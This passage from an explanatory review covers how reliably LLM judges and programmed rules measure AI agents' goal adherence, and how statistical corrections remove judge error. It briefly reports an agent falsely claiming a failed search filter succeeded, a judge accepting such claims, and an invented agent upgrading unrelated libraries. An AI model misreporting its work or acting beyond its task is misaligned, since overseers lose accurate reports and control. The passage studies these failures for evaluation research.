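| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 50.0% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 52.6% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 27.6% | 18.4% |

The judge scored every agent too high and the rules scored every agent too low, but both ranked Qwen2.5-VL above GPT-4o, while the experts ranked GPT-4o higher. The percentages imply about 78 runs per agent, so the gaps between these two agents amount to 2 to 7 runs and could be due to chance. Still, a researcher without the experts' labels might have taken the matching rankings as confirmation that Qwen2.5-VL was better.

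The judge often accepted the agent's own account. In one run, the agent repeatedly failed to apply a search filter and then wrote that it had succeeded, and the judge repeated the claim. In another, the user asked the agent to buy a box of cereal. The agent only put it in the shopping cart, but the judge credited it with a purchase.

The experts also marked runs in which the agent took unnecessary actions that could have side effects, which is closer to adherence than success is. Lù and colleagues tested a GPT-4o mini judge on finding these runs, using four versions of its input, and at best 7.2% of its flags were correct. All these models are now old, so the judges' figures are mainly of historical interest. The rules' weakness doesn't depend on the model, so a rule that requires an exact phrase would still reject the same sentence today.

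### Rules about the order of events

Some rules concern a sequence instead of a single action. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, write such rules in a form of linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time. One of their examples is

$$G(\text{search} \rightarrow F\,\text{cite})$$

$G$ means "at every step" and $F$ means "at this step or a later one", so the formula requires the agent to eventually follow every search with a citation. A run that searches, reads and cites satisfies the formula, but one that searches, cites and searches again breaks it because no citation follows the last search.

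In the invented login run, a similar rule could require the agent to run the tests at some point after every edit. The edit at step 6 satisfies this rule because the agent runs the tests at step 7. Renaming variables at step 9 breaks it because the agent never runs the tests again. A program can detect this violation only after the run ends, since the agent could still run the tests until then. A judge that reads only up to step 9 would have no reason to mark that step as a violation.

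Elkoussy and Perez also tested a rule about evidence, using agents that had to find where a function or class was defined in one of 16 Python projects. The rule counts an answer as grounded if every file path, identifier and number in it appeared in a tool's output. The researchers compared the rule with a judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which read the question, the full record and the answer, and decided whether the record supported every factual claim. Over 1,917 runs, the two agreed 77.6% of the time, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.09.

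Both figures follow from how rarely either instrument called an answer grounded. The rule did so for 20.9% of answers and the judge for 6.4%. Let $x$ be the percentage that both called grounded. The percentage that both called ungrounded is then $100 - 20.9 - 6.4 + x$, and the two together have to make 77.6:

$$x + (72.7 + x) = 77.6$$

This gives $x$ ≈ 2.5 and the following table, in percentages of all runs.

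| | Judge: grounded | Judge: not grounded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rule: grounded** | 2.5 | 18.4 | 20.9 |
| **Rule: not grounded** | 3.9 | 75.2 | 79.1 |
| **Total** | 6.4 | 93.6 | 100 |

With these totals, chance agreement would be 0.209 × 0.064 + 0.791 × 0.936 = 75.4%. Actual agreement is only 2.2 percentage points higher, out of a possible 24.6, which gives a kappa of 0.09. Nearly all the agreement comes from answers that both called ungrounded.

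About 60% of the answers that the judge called grounded had failed the rule, so the figures don't support Elkoussy and Perez's interpretation that, for the judge, passing the rule is necessary but not sufficient. If it were necessary, every answer that the judge called grounded would also pass the rule, so $x$ would be 6.4, agreement would be 85.5% and kappa would be 0.41.

The rule and the judge probably measure different things. A refusal passes the rule automatically because it names nothing the program could check, but a judge might reject a refusal that wrongly claims a function doesn't exist. Elkoussy and Perez found that most of the rise in grounded answers under a stricter prompt came from refusals. Conversely, an agent could list the folder `src`, see `parser.py` in it, and answer `src/parser.py`. A judge would accept that as supported, but the rule could fail it because the full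 path never appeared in an output.

The comparison used no human labels, so we can't tell from it whether the judges or the rules were right more often. To label the runs, people would first have needed to agree on what counts as grounded.

### Judge error, rule error or a different definition

The disagreements in these studies have three sources, and different evidence points to each.

| Source | Example | Evidence for it |
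|---|---|---|
| Judge error | The judge accepts an invented promise to the customer | People who apply the same rule to the same record reject the verdict, or the judge gives the same verdict after a researcher plants or removes the fault |
| Rule error | The rule rejects the right national park because the answer is a full sentence | The verdict changes when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't |
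| Different definitions | The rule requires an exact order of tool calls, while the judge looks at the result | People confirm both verdicts when asked about each separately |

A judge and a rule can disagree very often because they measure different things. Elkoussy and Perez had agents follow set procedures with simple arithmetic tools. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the right answer in 94.4% of runs but passed only 15.3% of the checks on the overall order of its tool calls. A judge that rated the answers would disagree with the order rule on most of those runs, and improving the judge or programming the rule more carefully wouldn't change that.

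To tell the sources apart, a researcher can ask reviewers two separate questions about each disputed step, first whether the agent did what the rule describes, and then whether the step departed from the assigned goal. At step 6 of the login run, the agent edits a file outside `auth` to fix the bug. Reviewers would answer yes to the first question and no to the second, so a folder rule that flags the step and a judge that passes it for serving the goal are both right. They would answer yes to both questions about step 11, where the agent upgrades three unrelated libraries, so the same judge would be wrong to pass it. If the rule flagged step 3 because the tests had left a temporary file behind, reviewers would answer no to both, and the rule would be wrong.

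An easier test is to give the judge the rule's exact wording. If the disagreement disappears, the judge was probably using a different definition. If it remains, as it did in *Claw-Eval*, either the judge or the rule is wrong, and someone has to read the step to find out which.

Reviewers should see the steps that the judge passed and the rule flagged, as well as those that the rule passed and the judge flagged. They also need a sample of steps on which the two agreed, because errors that both made appear only there. For an adherence curve, the sample should cover early and late steps separately. If disagreements become more common late in the run, the judge may have become less accurate, or the agent may have begun to deviate in ways that the rule can't detect. Mohammadi's scripted runs have only six steps, and none of the four studies reports disagreements by step position, so how disagreements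 change over a long run is still unknown.

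## How can known judge errors be removed from an adherence curve?

A researcher can correct an adherence curve if people have labelled enough steps from every part of the run to estimate the judge's error rate in each part. A correction that uses one error rate for the whole run can make the curve worse. Extra judges are a poor substitute for human labels, because language models tend to make the same mistakes. Researchers have tested these corrections mostly on chatbot answers and exam questions, and none of the studies below applied them to an adherence curve.

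### Working back from flags to deviations

The Rogan-Gladen correction recovers a true rate from the results of an imperfect test. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978 for medical screening. It solves the earlier flag-rate formula, $q = (1 - Sp) + p\,(Se + Sp - 1)$, for the true deviation rate $p$:

$$p = \frac{q + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}$$

The numerator subtracts the flags that the judge would raise even if no step deviated. Dividing by the denominator, known as Youden's J, scales the remainder up to the true rate. J equals paired discrimination for single steps. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* notes that the formula can't recover the true rate when J is 0, because it would divide by zero.

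The table applies the correction to the earlier case of apparent drift, where sensitivity was 0.80 throughout and specificity fell from 0.98 to 0.88.

| | Early steps | Late steps |
|---|---|---|
| True deviation rate | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Judge's flag rate | 0.098 | 0.188 |
| Corrected with separate error rates | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Corrected with one pooled specificity of 0.93 | 0.04 | 0.16 |

Separate error rates give the correct late estimate, (0.188 − 0.12) / 0.68 = 0.10. The pooled specificity gives (0.188 − 0.07) / 0.73 = 0.16. Pooling also makes the false trend steeper, since the raw flag rate rises by 0.09 but the corrected rate rises by 0.12. This happens because the formula subtracts the same amount from the early and late flag rates, which leaves their difference unchanged, and then divides by 0.73, which enlarges it.

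Pooling also fails in the hidden-drift example, where the deviation rate doubled from 0.10 to 0.20 while the judge's sensitivity halved. Correcting with a pooled sensitivity of 0.60 gives a rate of 0.13 at both ends of the run, so the curve stays flat. The researcher therefore needs human labels for steps from every part of the run and has to estimate the judge's error rates separately for each part.

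The correction can matter a lot when flags are rare. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether two reviewers of a scientific paper had made the same criticism, with a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%. The correction changed a raw rate of about 20% by less than one percentage point, because misses and false alarms nearly cancelled out. With the same error rates, a raw rate of 5% would be corrected to 2.1%, and most of the flags would be false alarms. A judge scoring a run of mostly adherent steps would be closer to the 5% case.

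### When the correction becomes unstable

A small J magnifies every error in the other numbers. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the approximate standard error, here in this section's notation:

$$\frac{1}{J}\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{n} + \frac{(1-p)^2\,Sp(1-Sp)}{m_0} + \frac{p^2\,Se(1-Se)}{m_1}}$$

The judge has scored $n$ steps, and people have labelled $m_0$ adherent steps and $m_1$ deviating steps. Suppose people labelled 200 adherent and 50 deviating steps in each half of the runs, and the judge scored so many steps that the first term is negligible. In the apparent-drift case, the late estimate would be 0.10 with a standard error of 0.03, and the estimated change from early to late would be zero, give or take 0.07. This would rule out a doubling of deviations, but not a rise from 0.10 to 0.15.

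Late in the run, more than 90% of the uncertainty comes from specificity, because most steps are adherent. An allocation rule from Lee and colleagues gives about three labelled adherent steps for every deviating one in this example, compared with nine in a random sample. A researcher could look for more deviating steps among those the judge flagged, but would then have to weight the labels to correct for this selection. Without weights, the measured sensitivity would be too high, and it would be 100% if people labelled only flagged steps.

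Two studies show how the correction fails with too little information. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a judge to check whether recommended titles were in a catalogue. For one film catalogue, the estimate of specificity came from only 3 labelled titles, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge of transaction agents flagged nothing in a batch where human reviewers had confirmed 23 defects. When a judge flags nothing, $q$ is zero, and the corrected rate is zero or negative whatever the sensitivity.

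*Catching One in Five* also warns against mixing units. It measured sensitivity as the share of defect patterns the judge caught, but the judge flagged single turns, so the corrected rates were only rough illustrations. Similarly, a judge's sensitivity to faulty runs can't be used to correct its flags on single steps.

*Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* notes that many published confidence intervals for the corrected rate assume the error rates are known exactly. Such intervals would be much too narrow if the judge's error rates were estimated from a few dozen human labels.

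### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, corrects the judge's average without estimating sensitivity or specificity. Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced it in 2023. Let $f$ be 1 if the judge flags a step and 0 if it doesn't, and let $y$ be the human label for the same step. With $n$ unlabelled steps and $m$ labelled ones,

$$\hat{p}_{PPI} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(y_j - f_j)$$

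The first term is the judge's flag rate, and the second is the average difference between human and judge ratings on the steps that both rated.

Suppose the judge flags 188 of 1,000 late steps. People then label another 100 late steps, chosen at random, and find that 10 deviate. The judge flagged 19 of those 100, including 8 of the 10 that deviate. On these 100 steps, the human rate minus the judge's rate is (10 − 19) / 100 = −0.09. Adding that difference to the judge's rate on the 1,000 steps gives a corrected rate of 0.188 − 0.09 = 0.098.

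The human labels alone would have given 0.10, so the judge is useful only if it makes the estimate more precise. A refinement called PPI++ lets the researcher choose how much weight $\lambda$ to give the judge:

$$\hat{p}_{PPI++} = \bar{y} + \lambda\,(\bar{f}_{\text{unlabelled}} - \bar{f}_{\text{labelled}})$$

If $\lambda$ is 0, the estimate uses only the human labels, and if it is 1, the result is ordinary PPI. The best value depends on how closely the judge's flags follow the human labels. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, derive the variance of each estimate. Their formulas give these standard errors for the apparent-drift case, with 1,000 unlabelled and 100 labelled steps in each part of the runs:

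| Method | Early steps | Late steps |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0.030 | 0.030 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 0.026 | 0.052 |
| PPI | 0.022 | 0.037 |
| PPI++ | 0.020 | 0.026 |

All four methods give the right rate on average, but two of them are less precise for late steps than using the labels alone. PPI++ avoids this by reducing the judge's weight from 0.72 early in the run to 0.36 late. Even so, its late estimate is only 13% more precise than one based on the 100 late labels alone.

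PPI also works with ratings from 1 to 5, and with slopes. To correct a slope, the researcher fits one line to all the judge's scores and another to the human score minus the judge's score on the labelled steps, then adds the two slopes. If the judge's scores fall by 0.020 points per step while the difference rises by 0.015, the corrected decline is 0.005 points per step. The slope correction works only if the labelled steps cover the whole run.

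### Which method suits which sample

PPI needs the labelled steps to be a random sample of the steps it corrects, whereas the Rogan-Gladen correction needs the judge's error rates to be the same in both sets. Lee and colleagues simulated labelled data in which the share of correct answers differed from the test data. PPI became biased, but Rogan-Gladen didn't because the judge's error rates stayed the same. A researcher who deliberately collected extra deviating steps would need the Rogan-Gladen correction or a weighted form of PPI.

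Neither method works if people label only early steps. In the apparent-drift case, the early gap between people and the judge is only 0.002, so PPI would put the late deviation rate at 0.19 instead of 0.10. The remedy is to group the steps into ranges of step numbers and correct each range separately. Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024) propose this kind of correction in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* and expect the largest gains where the judge's accuracy differs between groups.

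Both methods have worked as intended on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. Lee and colleagues estimated the win rates of six models, using GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and human votes on 10% of the comparisons. The Rogan-Gladen correction reduced the bias for all six models, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials.

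Chen and colleagues compared the two methods on three pairs of models from the same site, again with 10% of the human votes. In some tests, none of the uncorrected judge's intervals contained the true rate. The 90% intervals were 0.27 to 0.30 wide for PPI++ and 0.76 to 0.96 wide for Rogan-Gladen, which is nearly useless for a rate between 0 and 1. But each test had only 41 to 49 human labels. That many labels alone would give an interval about 0.25 wide by the usual formula, so the judges seem to have added no precision.

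Lee and colleagues also found that none of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough for the Rogan-Gladen estimate to beat using the same human labels directly, although GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark. The judge must be more accurate when deviations are rare. If 10% of steps deviate and the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, their condition requires both to be above about 0.93. With a less accurate judge, human labels are still needed to measure the curve's error, but PPI++ makes better use of them.

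### More judges, same mistakes

A majority vote among judges removes most of the errors they make independently. Suppose that nine judges each wrongly flag 12% of adherent late steps. If their errors were independent, the majority would wrongly flag only 0.2% of those steps. If they all made the same errors, the majority would still wrongly flag 12%.

A common summary of where a panel lies between these extremes is its effective number of independent judges. With $k$ judges and an average correlation $r$ between their errors,

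$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had judges from seven model families decide whether one sentence follows from another. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had judges choose the better of two answers.

| Panel | Study | Correlation of errors | Effective judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine models from seven families | Kohli | 0.39 | 2.2 |
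| Five small open models, two prompts each | Hossain and colleagues | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | Hossain and colleagues | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Six leading and five small open models | Hossain and colleagues | 0.19 | 3.8 |

The three leading models came from different companies and were each right about 92% of the time, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Adding other models gave more independent information, but the majority of the eleven-model panel was right on only 91.5% of pairs, compared with 93.3% for those three alone.

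Agreement among all the judges is also weaker evidence than it looks. When all nine of Kohli's judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. If judges with the same individual accuracy had made independent errors, their unanimous verdicts would almost never have been wrong. The whole panel was about as accurate as its best member on one dataset and less accurate on two others. Some of the sentence pairs they judged are ambiguous even to people, so unanimous verdicts might be right more often for clear deviations.

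A different type of judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared ordinary language models with JEV, the scoring model from the household-task experiments. The language models repeated nearly all of JEV's confident errors.

Asking one judge several times gives even less independent information. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* found correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between the errors in repeated answers from Qwen3 models, and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. The smallest Qwen3 model was right 46.3% of the time with one answer and 48.2% with a majority of five. *Rating Roulette* (2025) found that a majority of three answers was more accurate on average than a single answer, but in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), averaging did not remove the preference for whichever option comes first.

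Disagreement within a panel can show which steps are hard to judge, but not which errors every judge shares. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) notes that a shared error moves the panel's average without causing disagreement. If every judge became 0.3 points harsher late in a run, the panel's curve would fall by 0.3 there, and the judges would agree as much as before. Agreement within a panel therefore can't rule out shared errors that vary with step number, and none of these studies tested for them.

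Researchers also shouldn't count each judge's vote as a separate observation, because three judges rating the same 1,000 steps don't provide 3,000 independent ratings. Hossain and colleagues compared good and bad answers in samples of 100 pairs. In up to 28% of samples, treating every vote as independent produced a statistically significant result that disappeared under the correct test.

### Steps in one run are not independent

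The standard formulas for both corrections assume that steps are independent. But an agent that misreads its goal at step 20 may deviate for the next 50 steps, and the judge may score all of them wrongly for the same reason. The formula for effective judges also applies to labelled steps. If labels within a run have a correlation of 0.2, 100 labels from ten runs provide as much information as 36 independent labels. Taking one label from each of 100 runs would provide as much information as 100 independent labels, but it would take longer because the annotator would have to read part of a new run for each label.

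Broska and Howes (2026), in *Cluster-Robust Prediction-Powered Inference*, measured the effect of clustering on television news images in which software had identified politicians. Images from the same cluster resembled each other, and standard 95% PPI++ intervals contained the true value less than 60% of the time. Their method calculates uncertainty from whole clusters and can reach 95%. It also works when people label only some units in a cluster, which suits long runs. However, it assumes that every unit in a cluster has the same chance of being labelled, so a researcher who samples late steps more heavily should apply it to each part of the runs separately.

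Most methods that combine judges with human labels also assume a fixed sampling plan, according to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026). Annotators can break that assumption by choosing which steps to label next based on what they have already found, though some newer methods allow for this.

### Error rates can differ between agents

Error rates measured on one agent may be wrong for another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overrate models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company, because a judge accepts wrong answers that it would also have given. A judge of agents could likewise overlook deviations that it would also have made.

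*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) illustrates the effect of borrowed error rates. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 on a set of biology questions, but the judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at marking Gemma's answers (J = 0.09) than Qwen's (J = 0.38).

| Estimate | Gemma minus Qwen, percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | – |
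| Judge, uncorrected | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction made a wrong answer much worse, as pooled specificity did in the invented example. Using separate error rates removed the false certainty, but the resulting interval was too wide to use. PPI++ got the direction of the difference right but overestimated its size.

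A shared correction can also mislead when the judge's error rates look similar for both models. On mathematics questions, the judge's J did not differ significantly between the two models, and their true accuracy was almost equal, but the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and making a weaker claim when J is low, instead of searching for a correction that gives a better-looking result.

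### Human labels are uncertain too

Both corrections replace the judge's errors with the annotators' errors. If annotators tire and miss half of the late deviations, a constant true deviation rate of 0.10 would appear in the corrected curve as a fall from 0.10 to 0.05, and labeling more steps would not fix this. Lee and colleagues treat the human verdict as the truth and leave disagreement between people to future work.

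Human annotators can disagree substantially. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), pairs of annotators agreed in 88.4% of cases on whether a phone agent had succeeded. It is often harder to tell whether a single step deviates from the goal than whether a run succeeded. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the labelling form displayed the judge's verdicts, which could have biased the labels towards those verdicts and made the judge look more accurate than it was.

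### What to publish with the curve

A reader can check an adherence curve only if the researcher publishes the information behind it.

| What to publish | What a reader can check |
|---|---|
| The assigned goal, the rubric, the full prompt and the view | What the score measures, and whether the view changed as runs grew longer |
| The judge's exact version and settings, the scoring dates, and whether each step had its own request | Whether the judge could have changed between steps or between groups of runs |
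| The number of runs and scored steps at each position, with unclear and unreadable verdicts counted separately | Whether the late part of the curve comes from a few unusual runs |
| The uncorrected curve beside the corrected one | How much of the trend comes from the correction |
| Sensitivity and specificity for each part of the run and each agent, with the number of labels behind them | Whether the judge's errors vary with position, and whether J is large enough for a correction |
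| How the researcher chose the labelled steps, how well annotators agreed, and whether they saw the judge's verdicts | Whether the labels are a fair standard |
| The correction method and confidence intervals that treat each run as a unit | Whether the trend is larger than the uncertainty |
| For a panel, the correlation between the judges' errors | How much independent information the panel adds |
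| The run records, every score and the judge's written reasons | Whether another judge or another rubric gives the same curve |

The number of runs averaged at each step matters because runs end at different times. Suppose that 80 runs with an average score of 4.5 end at step 50, while 20 runs with an average of 3.5 continue to step 100. The curve then falls from 4.3 to 3.5 after step 50, although no agent has changed its behaviour. Plotting the 20 longer runs separately would show a flat line at 3.5.

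Unreadable verdicts should be counted because whatever the software records in their place can distort the results. In a debate experiment from *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, the software recorded any unreadable first-round verdict as a vote for answer A and didn't save the original text. The researchers therefore couldn't tell how much of the later change in verdicts came from the debate. If a scoring program instead repeats the previous score, as Menon and colleagues' program did when the agent couldn't invest, the curve will look steadier than the agent was.
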